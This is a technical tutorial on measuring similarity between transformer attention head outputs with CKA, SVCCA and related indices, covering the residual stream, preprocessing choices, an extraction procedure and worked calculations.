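# Comparing attention head outputs with CKA, SVCCA and related similarity indices

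## What a head writes and what a similarity index compares

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) are similarity indices for neural networks. Each takes two tables of numbers, recorded from two parts of a network (or from two networks) on the same inputs, and returns a single score that is high when the tables share structure. Researchers first used the indices on whole layers, mostly in image classifiers. More recently they have used them on attention heads, the small parallel units inside a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Whether a high score between two heads means that they do the same job depends first of all on what a head produces.

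### The residual stream and its sum over heads

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each. The vector starts as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream.

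A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. For one token, *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the update in layer $l$ as

$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $r$ is the residual stream, $m_l$ is what the MLP adds and $a_{l,h}$ is what head $h$ adds. That last vector is the head output.

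A head computes its output in three steps. First, it multiplies each token's vector by a value matrix to get a shorter value vector. Second, for each token, it takes a weighted average of the value vectors at that position and earlier ones. This average is the pre-projection output. The head computes the weights separately, using its query and key matrices. They are non-negative and sum to one, and the full table of weights is the attention pattern. Third, the head multiplies the average by its output matrix to return it to the width of the residual stream.

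Most descriptions of transformers obscure the third step. They stack the pre-projection outputs of all the heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix $W_O$, which makes for a faster computation on real hardware. But $W_O$ splits into blocks, one per head, and the product then falls apart into a sum:

$$O = [Z_1, \dots, Z_H]\,W_O = \sum_{h=1}^{H} Z_h W_O^{h} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} O_h$$

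Here $Z_h$ holds the pre-projection outputs of head $h$, one row per token, and $O_h$ holds its head outputs. The two forms are exactly equivalent, so speaking of "what this head added" involves no approximation. (Some models also add a constant bias vector after $W_O$. It belongs to the layer and to no head in particular.)

GPT-2 small, an openly available language model from 2019, makes the sizes concrete. It has 12 layers of 12 heads, a residual stream of width 768 and a head dimension of 64. For a text of $n$ tokens, one head involves these tables:

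| Table | Symbol | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Input from the residual stream, after normalisation | $X$ | $n \times 768$ |
| Value matrix | $W_V^h$ | $768 \times 64$ |
| Attention pattern | $A_h$ | $n \times n$ |
| Pre-projection output, $A_h X W_V^h$ | $Z_h$ | $n \times 64$ |
| Block of the output matrix | $W_O^h$ | $64 \times 768$ |
| Head output, $Z_h W_O^h$ | $O_h$ | $n \times 768$ |

The head output has 768 columns but passes through a bottleneck of 64 dimensions, so its rank is at most 64. However long the text, every vector the head adds lies in the same 64-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. The 12 heads of one layer could just fill the 768 dimensions if their subspaces never overlapped ($12 \times 64 = 768$), but the model's 144 heads have 9,216 output dimensions in total, twelve times the number available. Heads in different layers must therefore share directions. Heads in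 the same layer seem to share them too. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* that the summed output of an attention layer has an effective dimensionality of only about 60% of the full width, and they suggest overlap between heads as an intuitive explanation. Because that figure describes whole layers, it doesn't show which heads overlap.

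### From outputs to a Gram matrix

To compare two heads, a researcher runs the model over some text and stores each head's outputs in an activation matrix, with one row per token and one column per dimension. Each row must refer to the same token in the same text in both matrices, but the columns need not correspond.

The next step is centring, which subtracts from each column its mean over the tokens. Suppose a head adds the vector (10, 1) at one token and (10, −1) at another. The inner product of the first vector with itself is 101, and its inner product with the second is 99, so the two tokens look almost identical. The mean is (10, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the inner products become 1 and −1, so the two vectors now point in opposite directions. Centring removes whatever the head adds at every token regardless of the text, including the effect of any bias on the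 value vectors, which is the same at every token because the attention weights sum to one.

The Gram matrix of a centred activation matrix $X$ is $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$. Its $(i, j)$ entry is the inner product of the head's centred outputs at tokens $i$ and $j$. The entry is large and positive where both outputs depart from the average in the same direction, negative where they depart in opposite directions, and near zero where the departures are nearly orthogonal. The matrix is $n \times n$ for $n$ tokens whether the head has 64 or 128 dimensions, so heads from models of different sizes give matrices of the same shape.

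Suppose a head adds roughly one vector at every token that follows a comma and a quite different vector everywhere else. Its Gram matrix will have a block of high values for pairs of tokens after commas. A second head will have a similar Gram matrix if it distinguishes between tokens in the same way, grouping and separating the same ones to the same relative degree, whatever vectors it uses. But the second head might write to a part of the residual stream that shares no direction with the first, and a later layer that reads from one set of directions would then pick up nothing from the other.

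The idea of comparing such tables comes from neuroscience, as Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) note in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Neuroscientists use representational similarity matrices to compare brain areas, individuals and even species, where no neuron in one brain has an obvious counterpart in another. For single attention heads, *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) builds a closely related table of similarities between a head's output vectors and compares it with the head's attention pattern. Nearly all heads in the last layers of the network it studies have similar, column-shaped attention patterns. Their outputs are less uniform, and in layer 11 the strong similarities are mostly between nearby tokens, with head 8 a notable exception.

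### Patterns, weights and outputs

Attention heads can be similar in where they attend, in their weights, or in what they output, and published work uses much the same words, such as "similarity" and "redundancy", for all three.

Attention patterns are the easiest to compare, since each row is a probability distribution over the same tokens. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Redundancy in Attention with Reuse Transformers*, used total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two distributions. Their similarity between patterns $A$ and $A'$ is

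$$S(A, A') = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n} \frac{1}{2}\sum_{q=1}^{n} |A_{pq} - A'_{pq}|$$

so that 1 means identical patterns and 0 means patterns that never put weight on the same token. They averaged this over 10,000 inputs and looked for each head's closest match in another layer. In a 24-layer version of BERT (a language model that Google released in 2018) with 16 heads per layer, the best-matched head in a layer scored around 0.8 against the layer before. The worst-matched head scored below 0.5. Much of this seems to come from training on real language, since a smaller BERT that they trained on random data had less similar patterns, whichever kind of text they then used for the measurement.

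In *On Attention Redundancy*, Bian, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared the attention patterns of every pair of heads in BERT-base. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the result is a 144 × 144 table, which they call an attention redundancy matrix. With the Jensen-Shannon distance, another measure of difference between distributions, heads in the same or neighbouring layers formed clear clusters. These clusters barely changed when the researchers fine-tuned the model on a new task, and very similar ones appeared when the input was a random string of tokens. The clusters did depend on the choice of distance. Measures that compare patterns token by token grouped the layers into the first four, the middle six and the last two, while measures that compare whole patterns gave less distinct groups, with a broad middle group of ten layers. One of the whole-pattern measures was a canonical correlation,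 the statistic SVCCA is based on, so the name of an index isn't enough to determine whether a study compared attention patterns or head outputs.

Heads can be compared by their weights without running any text through the model. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) takes the 64-dimensional subspace spanned by a weight matrix of one head in GPT-2 small and measures its overlap with the subspace of another head's matrix. The score runs from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. It ignores how strongly the weights stretch each direction, whereas the older Composition Score of Elhage and colleagues emphasizes directions that the matrices amplify. The two measures correlate strongly over all pairs of heads, with rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.89 depending on which matrices are compared.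 Among the pairs that either measure ranks in its top 3%, which are the pairs of most interest, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19.

Agreement on one of these objects does not carry over to the others, and small cases are enough to show it.

Two heads can have the same attention pattern and produce unrelated outputs. Suppose both attend entirely to the previous token, so their total-variation similarity is exactly 1. The first copies forward whether that token was a noun, and the second whether it had a capital letter. Over four tokens, the first head outputs 1, 1, −1, −1 along its direction, and the second outputs 1, −1, 1, −1 along its own. Both lists are already centred. The entry for tokens 1 and 2 is +1 in the first head's Gram matrix and −1 in the second's. Multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the sixteen products gives 0, so the outputs have no similarity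 by this measure. The architecture allows this because, as Elhage and colleagues stress, which tokens a head moves information from is completely separable from what information it moves.

Two heads can have different attention patterns but the same output. In "the cat saw the dog", suppose one head puts all its attention from "dog" on the first "the", and another puts it all on the second. If the value vectors depend only on the word and both heads have the same value and output matrices, their outputs at "dog" are equal.

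*Different weights, same output.* Take any 64 × 64 rotation, apply it to a head's value vectors, and undo it in the head's output matrix. The numbers in both matrices change and the head output doesn't. Jin, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Align Attention Heads Before Merging Them*, put this freedom to work in LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta. As the model came, the value vectors of most pairs of heads in a layer were almost orthogonal, with an average cosine similarity near zero. A rotation that they fitted for each pair raised the similarity markedly and left the model's behaviour untouched. Comparing raw weights or raw value vectors entry by entry would have missed whatever those heads had in common. (The subspace score of Yamagiwa and colleagues would not have changed under such a rotation, which is a point in its favour.)

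### Why compare outputs

A head's attention pattern and weights affect the rest of the network only through its output, so a claim that two heads are redundant is a claim about their outputs. The Reuse Transformer, proposed by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, copies attention patterns from one layer to the next to avoid recomputing them, but every head keeps its own value and output matrices. Similar patterns justify this sharing, but deleting a head would require evidence about its output as well.

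The most common practical reason to measure similarity between heads is to delete some of them or store less for each. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (2026) groups heads that behave alike and keeps representatives of each group. Jin and colleagues merge heads by grouping them according to the similarity of their keys or values, aligning each group by rotation, and training the model until each group shares one set of keys and values, which saves memory during text generation. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) reduces the same memory use by reconstructing some heads' keys and values as linear combinations of the keys and values of a few other heads. With five reference heads, the reconstruction explained about 76% of the variance of the keys on ordinary web text. Errors in the values did considerably more damage than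 errors in the keys, which is plausible because values enter the output directly, while keys only affect the weights of an average. However, keys and values only contribute to a head's output, and direct tests are needed to determine how far similar outputs make a head replaceable.

The other motive is matching heads between models. When the same architecture is trained twice from different random starting points, there is no reason to expect head 3 of one model to correspond to head 3 of the other. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models up to 50 times each and looked for each head's best match in the same layer of every other run. In an 8-layer model, the average best match had a cosine similarity of 1.0 in layer 1 and only about 0.70 in layer 5. They compared attention patterns, arguing that patterns share a common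 basis of tokens and that CKA, CCA and SVCCA can mislead. The second reason has merit, but the first is weaker than it looks, because a Gram matrix of outputs is also a token-by-token table and needs no shared basis either. Comparing only patterns also means that two heads that attend alike but move different information would count as a perfect match.

### Where the indices came from

Several of these indices derive from canonical correlation analysis (CCA), a statistical method that finds the directions in two sets of measurements that correlate most. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, used it to compare network layers after discarding low-variance directions as mostly noise. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, objected that SVCCA weights the remaining directions equally. They proposed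 projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA), which gives more weight to directions that account for more of the layer's activity. Kornblith and colleagues then argued that an index that ignores every invertible linear change of the activations, as plain CCA does, cannot tell representations apart once they have at least as many dimensions as there are data points. Their alternative, CKA, compares Gram matrices, and it identified corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting points where the CCA-based indices failed. The SVCCA and PWCCA experiments used convolutional image networks, and the PWCCA experiments also used recurrent ones. None of the three methods was designed for a head's 64-dimensional bottleneck.

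## Choosing the tensor, the tokens and the preprocessing

Comparing two heads requires deciding which vectors to record, at which tokens, and what to subtract or rescale before computing an index. Some of these decisions can change the CKA of the same pair of heads from near 0 to 1.

### Head output or pre-projection output

Two recent studies of single heads use the pre-projection output. In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) studied the Differential Transformer, in which each head subtracts one attention pattern from another. They found lower CKA between its heads than between the heads of a standard Llama-style model, and took this as a sign of less redundancy. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* builds its token-similarity tables from the pre-projection outputs of BERT's heads,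 where each head produces 64 numbers for each of 128 tokens.

One reason to use the outputs from before the projection is that they take less storage. For 10,000 tokens in GPT-2 small, the pre-projection outputs of all 144 heads take, by calculation, about 370 megabytes at four bytes per number, and the head outputs take twelve times as much, about 4.4 gigabytes. But this only affects which outputs to save, because a researcher can compute the head outputs when needed by multiplying each head's saved pre-projection outputs by its block of the output matrix. A better reason is that some questions concern the values themselves. For example, Jin and colleagues merge heads by merging their keys and values, and similarity after the projection is less relevant for that purpose.

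For claims about redundancy, however, the pre-projection output has a serious defect, because its scale in each direction is partly arbitrary. Suppose a head's pre-projection output has two uncorrelated dimensions, $a$ and $b$, each with variance 1, and its output matrix passes both on unchanged. A second head's pre-projection output is only $a$. The CKA between the two is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. If we multiply the first head's value weights for $a$ by 10 and divide the matching row of its output matrix by 10, the head output and the model's behavior stay the same. But the pre-projection output is now $(10a, b)$, and its CKA with the second head's is $100/\sqrt{10{,}001}$, which is above 0.9999. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, discourages such lopsided splits, so the distortion in real models is probably much smaller. Still, there is no reason to accept it, since using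 the head output avoids it and takes only one more matrix multiplication.

Kong and colleagues later built an add-on that gives pretrained models a subtraction similar to the Differential Transformer's, and again reported lower CKA between heads. Their procedure retrains the output matrix along with the add-on. Because CKA was computed before the output projection, it does not capture any effect of that retraining on how much the heads overlap in the residual stream.

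Some recent models, including OLMo-2 and Gemma 3, normalise the summed output of the attention layer before adding it to the residual stream. This scales each head's contribution by a factor that depends on all the heads at that token, so a researcher who wants the vector that reaches the stream has to apply that factor.

### A layer's own output or the accumulated stream

When comparing whole layers, a researcher can record either what each layer adds to the residual stream or the residual stream after that addition. The second option makes almost any two neighbouring layers look alike.

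A calculation shows how strong the effect is. Let $S$ be the centred stream before a layer and $F$ the layer's centred output, with Gram matrices $K_S$ and $K_F$. Linear CKA multiplies two Gram matrices entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the norms of both matrices. Suppose that $F$ is uncorrelated with $S$ and lies in a separate subspace. The Gram matrix of the new stream is then $K_S + K_F$, the inner product of $K_S$ with $K_F$ is zero, and

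$$\mathrm{CKA}(S, S+F) = \frac{\lVert K_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert K_S\rVert^2 + \lVert K_F\rVert^2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \lVert K_F\rVert^2/\lVert K_S\rVert^2}}$$

The norm of a Gram matrix depends on the total variance and on how many directions share it. The participation ratio measures how widely the variance is shared. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the ratio is $(\sum\lambda_i)^2/\sum\lambda_i^2$, which equals 10 for ten equal directions and approaches 1 when a single direction dominates. Up to a constant, $\lVert K\rVert^2$ is the squared total variance divided by the participation ratio. So if the layer's output has 10% of the stream's variance and the same participation ratio, the fraction under the root is $0.1^2 = 0.01$, and the CKA between the stream before and after the layer is $1/\sqrt{1.01} \approx 0.995$, even though the CKA between the stream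 and the layer's own output is 0. If the layer's output has as much variance as the stream, again with the same participation ratio, the before-and-after CKA is still 0.71.

*Deja Vu* (2023) reports that in the OPT family of language models, the residual stream has a significantly greater norm than the output of each attention or MLP block, except in the first layer. It also reports that the cosine similarity between the stream before and after a block is close to 1, while the cosine similarity between the stream and the block's output is close to 0.

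Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate how similar the residual stream would be across layers from accumulation alone. If every layer's output has the same covariance and is uncorrelated with the others, the CKA between the streams after layers $l$ and $m$, with $l < m$, is $l/m$. The streams after layers 31 and 32 therefore score 0.97 even though the two layers' outputs are uncorrelated. Averaging over all pairs of layers, they derive an effective number of distinct states of $2L/(L+1)$ for $L$ layers, which stays below 2 at any depth. In fifteen of the sixteen language models they measured, the effective number was 20% to 44% lower than this formula gives. They attribute most of the extra similarity to correlation between the layers' outputs, and they warn against reading it as evidence of unused layers.

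Kornblith and colleagues had seen the same split in a ResNet-62, an image network whose blocks also add their output to a running total. The architecture produced a grid pattern in the CKA between layers, because activations recorded after the residual addition resembled one another, while activations from inside the blocks did not. They also trained ten small Transformer encoders for translation and tried to match each sublayer (attention or feed-forward) to its counterpart in another run. Linear CKA found the right one 86.0% of the time from the sublayer's own output and 73.6% of the time from the stream after the addition. One nonlinear version of CKA did better with the stream, at 98.1% compared with 89.1% for the sublayer's own output, so the stream can also be useful for matching.

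Gahtan and colleagues measure the residual stream because later layers take it as input and because skipping a layer changes it. If the question is what a layer contributes, though, the layer's own output is the right tensor. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024), which tracks small language models through training, defines a layer's activations as its updates to the stream for this reason. The case for using the output is even stronger for a single head, because one head usually accounts for only a fraction of its layer's share of the variance.

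### Which text, and how much of it

The similarity score between two heads depends on the text used to compute it. For example, a head that copies the continuation of a repeated phrase does little in text without repetition, and its output there may look like that of any other inactive head.

The best measurements of this dependence come from vision. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) computed linear CKA between all pairs of 64 vision models on 23 image datasets, and checked whether the pairs that scored high on one dataset also scored high on another. The correlation averaged 0.756 over all pairs of datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.124, so the ranking of model pairs carries over fairly well, but the scores themselves shift. Pairs with middling similarity shifted the most between datasets, while pairs near either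 end of the scale changed little. Similarities measured on medical scans or photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with those measured on almost every other dataset.

There is less evidence for language models. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of pairs from 23 models on Wikipedia text, two sets of maths problems and a set of questions about truthfulness. The scores from grade-school maths and from Wikipedia agreed relatively poorly. Both studies compare whole models. Heads are probably more sensitive to the choice of text, since many act only in particular contexts. It therefore seems wise to score every pair of heads on at least two kinds of text and report each score.

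Ciernik and colleagues tested how many images CKA needs for its scores to stabilise, taking between 1 and 40 from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Linear CKA needed 10 per class, or 10,000 images. CKA with a narrow kernel, which depends more on near neighbours, needed 30,000.

The number of tokens also has to be large relative to the number of dimensions, especially for CCA, which cannot tell representations apart once they have as many dimensions as there are tokens. CCA scores are inflated even before that point. With 101 tokens, for example, the centred columns of any activation matrix lie in a 100-dimensional space. Two heads of rank 64 must then share at least $64 + 64 - 100 = 28$ directions, so at least 28 of their 64 canonical correlations equal 1 whatever the heads do. Linear CKA has no such threshold, although its chance level also rises when tokens are few. Potter and colleagues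 had between 817 and 1,319 rows per dataset, fewer than the width of their larger models, and checked that their findings held with versions of CKA that correct for this bias.

### One row per token, or one per passage

Studies differ in what each row of the activation matrix represents. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) uses one row per token for attention and MLP outputs and concatenates the sequences. *One Wide Feedforward is All You Need* (2023) averages each module's output over a sentence, and Gahtan and colleagues average the residual stream over a passage. Potter and colleagues keep only the last token of each prompt, as does *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026).

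Averaging head outputs over each passage is risky because much of what a head does is treat neighbouring tokens differently. Suppose one head writes a fixed vector only at commas, and another writes a fixed vector only at the token after each comma. If commas are 5% of tokens, the heads' activities have a correlation of about −0.05, and their CKA is about 0.003. After averaging, if no passage ends in a comma, both heads' outputs are proportional to the number of commas per token in each passage, so their CKA is 1. Keeping only the last token avoids this mixing but samples a single kind of position, often the end of a question. One row per token is therefore the sensible default for heads.

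One drawback is that tokens from the same text are not independent. In the BERT study, the strongest similarities between a head's output vectors lie anywhere in the text in layer 1, almost entirely between close neighbours in layer 6, and mostly within a sentence in layer 11. So another token from the same sentence adds less information than a token from a new document. By a rough formula from survey statistics, if each document contributes $m$ rows with correlation $\rho$ between them, the effective number of rows is the actual number divided by $1 + (m-1)\rho$. At $\rho = 0.1$, 10,000 tokens are equivalent to about 900 independent ones if taken 100 to a document, and about 5,300 if taken 10 to a document. The formula applies to averages and not to CKA, so these figures are only a guide, but they support using many documents and few tokens from each. Because tokens within a document are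 correlated, error bars should also come from resampling documents.

Some rows should be left out, most clearly padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. For example, two heads might have unrelated outputs on real tokens, each with a mean of zero and a participation ratio of 20, while at padding each outputs a fixed vector as long as its typical output. If 20% of the rows are padding, both Gram matrices contain the same contrast between padding and text, and by calculation the CKA rises from 0 to about 0.44. Markers for the start or end of a text raise a similar problem. Kornblith and colleagues left out end-of-sentence tokens, which gave them 75,804 rows from 3,000 sentences. The first position should be considered separately because many models give it an extremely large vector. When Gahtan and colleagues excluded it for Llama-3.1-8B, the model's shortfall from their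 reference value rose from 24% to 41%.

### What centring and scaling do to a head

Centring removes the mean output. Part of that mean comes from the value bias $b$, which contributes $b^{\mathsf T}W_O^h$ on any text. The rest depends on the sample. If a head adds one vector throughout legal text and another throughout recipes, its output is constant on either collection alone but varies on a mixture of the two.

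Without centring, a constant vector $c$ in every output adds $\lVert c\rVert^2$ to every entry of the token-similarity table. *Self-attention vector output similarities* neither centres nor normalises, though it sets the diagonal to zero. It finds that, in a given text, most of a head's strongest similarities involve a single token, and that this token tends to differ between heads. The study interprets this as specialisation, but one token with an unusually long output vector would produce the same pattern, because dot products grow with length.

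The drawback of centring is that CKA ignores each head's mean output. If the mean makes up 99% of a head's squared output, CKA compares only the remaining 1%. Two such heads can score 1 even though they add very different constant vectors. They can also score 0 even though a constant vector could replace nearly all of either head's output. The mean's share of the squared output takes one line of code to compute and is worth reporting beside the score.

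Before a later layer reads the residual stream, layer normalisation divides each token's vector by its overall size and multiplies each column by a learned factor. A head output of fixed length therefore has less effect at a token where the stream is large. A researcher can account for this by dividing each row of the head output by the stream's scale at that token. If the scale is four times as large at one token as elsewhere, that token's row and column in the uncentred Gram matrix shrink to a quarter, and its diagonal entry to a sixteenth. The division has to come before centring, because dividing afterwards would make the column means nonzero. Scaling every row to unit length, as Ciernik and colleagues did for images, is more drastic. If a head adds almost nothing at most tokens, those weak outputs would count as much as its strong ones.

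The learned column factors also affect the results. In Kornblith and colleagues' translation encoders, linear CKA matched sublayers correctly 78.6% of the time on the normalised stream before the factors were applied and 95.6% of the time after. CCA scored 85.3% in both cases because it is unaffected by this rescaling. These figures are for whole layers. Head outputs have no single correct set of factors, because each later layer has its own, so the simplest policy is to leave them out.

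### Heads that share value weights

In GPT-2 and BERT, every head has its own value matrix. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value weights. Each head in a group still computes its own queries, and the output projection still acts on all the heads' results (*GTA*, 2025). Yamagiwa and colleagues say their results on older designs may not carry over to models that use grouped-query attention or two other schemes that share or compress keys and values.

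The choice of tensor matters even more with grouped-query attention, where heads in the same group average the same value vectors, each with its own attention weights. If two of these heads have the same attention patterns, their pre-projection outputs are identical and their CKA is exactly 1. Their outputs after projection can still be unrelated, because each head has its own block of the output matrix and the two blocks may pass on different features.

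Even when the attention patterns differ, shared values tend to raise scores within a group, so a high score there is weaker evidence that training made two heads alike. In a layer of 32 heads in groups of four, 48 of the 496 pairs fall within a group, and these are worth averaging separately. Models converted from ordinary attention need more caution. Jin and colleagues choose the groups by repeatedly swapping two heads at random and keeping swaps that raise the total similarity within groups, so high scores inside those groups partly reflect the selection method.

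### A minimal extraction procedure

1. Choose text of the kind the claim is about, and a second kind for comparison. For each, draw about 1,000 documents and pick ten token positions at random in every one, skipping padding, special markers and the first position.
2. Run the model on the complete documents with dropout off, so that every sampled token keeps its context. Use the same documents and positions for all heads and all models.
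3. Record the input to each attention layer's output projection at the sampled positions. Cut it into one block of columns per head to get the pre-projection outputs.
4. Multiply each block by the matching rows of the output matrix to get the head outputs. Leave out the bias that follows the projection, and apply any normalisation that the model places between the attention layer and the stream.
5. Decide whether to divide each row by the stream's scale at that token. If so, do it now.
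6. Compute and save the mean's share of each head's squared output, then subtract the column means. Use double precision, as Gahtan and colleagues do.
7. Store the document and position of every row, and the value group of every head.
8. Compute the scores on half of the documents and on all of them. If they differ by more than the differences under study, draw more documents.

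## Computing CKA, SVCCA and related indices

The extraction procedure produces one centred activation matrix per head. Two of these matrices, $X$ and $Y$, have one row for each of the same $n$ tokens, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ columns respectively (written $p$ when the two are equal).

In an example small enough to work by hand, a head's pre-projection outputs at four tokens are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Its output projection doubles the second coordinate, so the head outputs are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). Let $X$ hold the pre-projection outputs and $Y$ the head outputs, both of which are already centred. The indices give different scores for $X$ and $Y$, even though both come from the same head.

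### Linear CKA

CKA is a normalised form of the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic that began as a test of whether two sets of variables are independent. With Gram matrices $K = XX^{\mathsf T}$ and $L = YY^{\mathsf T}$, the standard estimate is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L) = \frac{1}{(n-1)^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \tfrac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T}$$

The matrix $H$ does the centring, so it changes nothing if the columns of $X$ and $Y$ already have mean zero. The trace is then the sum of the entry-by-entry products of $K$ and $L$. HSIC grows with the size of the outputs, and CKA removes that dependence:

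$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(K, K)}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

For plain inner products there is a shortcut. The sum of products of the two $n \times n$ Gram matrices equals the sum of the squared entries of a much smaller table, $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, which is the cross-covariance of the two heads times a constant. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\mathsf T}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\mathsf T}Y\rVert_F}$$

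where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Statisticians have long known the same quantity as the RV coefficient, as Kornblith and colleagues point out.

In the example, $X^{\mathsf T}Y$, $X^{\mathsf T}X$ and $Y^{\mathsf T}Y$ are diagonal matrices with diagonal entries (2, 4), (2, 2) and (2, 8), respectively. The numerator is $4 + 16 = 20$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{68} \approx 23.3$, so the CKA is about 0.86.

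The Gram matrix and cross-covariance routes give the same number but need very different amounts of memory and computation. For 10,000 tokens, one Gram matrix has 100 million entries and takes 800 megabytes in double precision. The cross-covariance of two 64-column tables has 4,096 entries, takes 33 kilobytes, and needs about 41 million multiplications. All 10,296 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small need roughly $4 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications, which is not much work for a modern processor. The Gram route needs less memory and computation only when there are fewer tokens than columns.

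Head outputs have 768 columns, but a 64-column table can replace them because only the Gram matrix matters. The Gram matrix of the head outputs is $Z_h M_h Z_h^{\mathsf T}$, where $Z_h$ is the centred pre-projection output and $M_h = W_O^h (W_O^h)^{\mathsf T}$ is a 64 × 64 matrix that depends only on the weights. For any 64 × 64 matrix $R_h$ with $R_h R_h^{\mathsf T} = M_h$, such as a Cholesky factor, $Z_h R_h$ has 64 columns and the same Gram matrix as the head output.

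### CCA

Canonical correlation analysis looks for a direction in $X$ and a direction in $Y$ along which the outputs correlate as strongly as possible over the tokens. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues until the smaller table has no directions left. In practice there is no need for a search:

1. Compute an orthonormal basis $Q_X$ for the columns of $X$, and $Q_Y$ for the columns of $Y$, using a QR or singular value decomposition.
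2. Multiply them to get $Q_X^{\mathsf T}Q_Y$.
3. Take its singular values. These are the canonical correlations $\rho_1 \ge \rho_2 \ge \dots$
4. Average them, or average their squares.

Both averages appear in the literature under the name CCA. With $p_1 \le p_2$, they are

$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i, \qquad R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i=1}^{p_1}\rho_i^2 = \frac{\lVert Q_Y^{\mathsf T}Q_X\rVert_F^2}{p_1}$$

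Correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.5 by the first and 0.41 by the second.

In the example, the first columns of $X$ and $Y$ are both proportional to $(1, -1, 0, 0)$, and the second columns are both proportional to $(0, 0, 1, -1)$. Step 1 divides each column by its length, which removes the doubling. The two bases are then identical, so both correlations are 1 and mean CCA is 1.

Head outputs have 768 columns but a rank of at most 64, so a CCA routine that requires independent columns will either fail or fill the other 704 basis vectors with rounding noise. If the routine drops those vectors but still divides by 768, a head compared with itself scores $64/768 \approx 0.08$. The simplest fix is to run CCA on the pre-projection outputs. These have the same column space as the projected outputs, and so give the same correlations, as long as the head's block of the output matrix has full rank.

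### What the variances add

The difference between 0.86 and 1 comes from the weights on the principal components. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th principal component of $X$, written as a list of $n$ values (one per token) and scaled to unit length. Let $\lambda_X^i$ be the matching eigenvalue of the Gram matrix, which is proportional to the variance along that component. Write $c_{ij}$ for the squared inner product of $u_X^i$ and $u_Y^j$. Kornblith and colleagues show that

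$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p_1}\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}, \qquad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} c_{ij}\,\lambda_X^i\,\lambda_Y^j}{\lVert\lambda_X\rVert\,\lVert\lambda_Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\lambda_X\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues of $X$'s Gram matrix, and $\lVert\lambda_Y\rVert$ is the same for $Y$.

CCA and CKA both square the inner product of the token values for every pair of components, one from each head. CCA weights all pairs equally, while CKA weights each pair by the product of its components' variances. If both components in one pair have ten times the variance of those in another, CKA counts that pair a hundred times as much. A few high-variance components can therefore largely determine the CKA score.

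In the example, the components of the two tables coincide, and the eigenvalues are 2 and 2 for $X$, and 2 and 8 for $Y$. CCA is 1 because it averages two perfect matches. CKA is $(2\times 2 + 2\times 8)/(\sqrt 8\,\sqrt{68})$, which is less than 1 because the variances have different proportions in the two tables.

CCA is CKA applied to the orthonormal bases $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$, apart from a factor that equals 1 when the ranks are equal. Canonical ridge, a variant of CCA, interpolates between the two by adding a penalty $\kappa$, which replaces each weight $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\kappa)$. With suitable normalisation, $\kappa = 0$ gives CCA, and the score approaches CKA as $\kappa$ grows. Kornblith and colleagues considered the intermediate values less useful for exploratory work, because having to choose the penalty makes the meaning of "similarity" more ambiguous.

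### SVCCA and PWCCA

SVCCA and PWCCA both try to limit the influence of weak directions while keeping the canonical correlations.

SVCCA discards directions with little variance before running CCA. Raghu and colleagues compute a singular value decomposition of each table and keep enough of the top directions to explain 99% of the variance. In the example, the weaker direction of $Y$ has 20% of the variance, so both directions are kept and SVCCA is 1.

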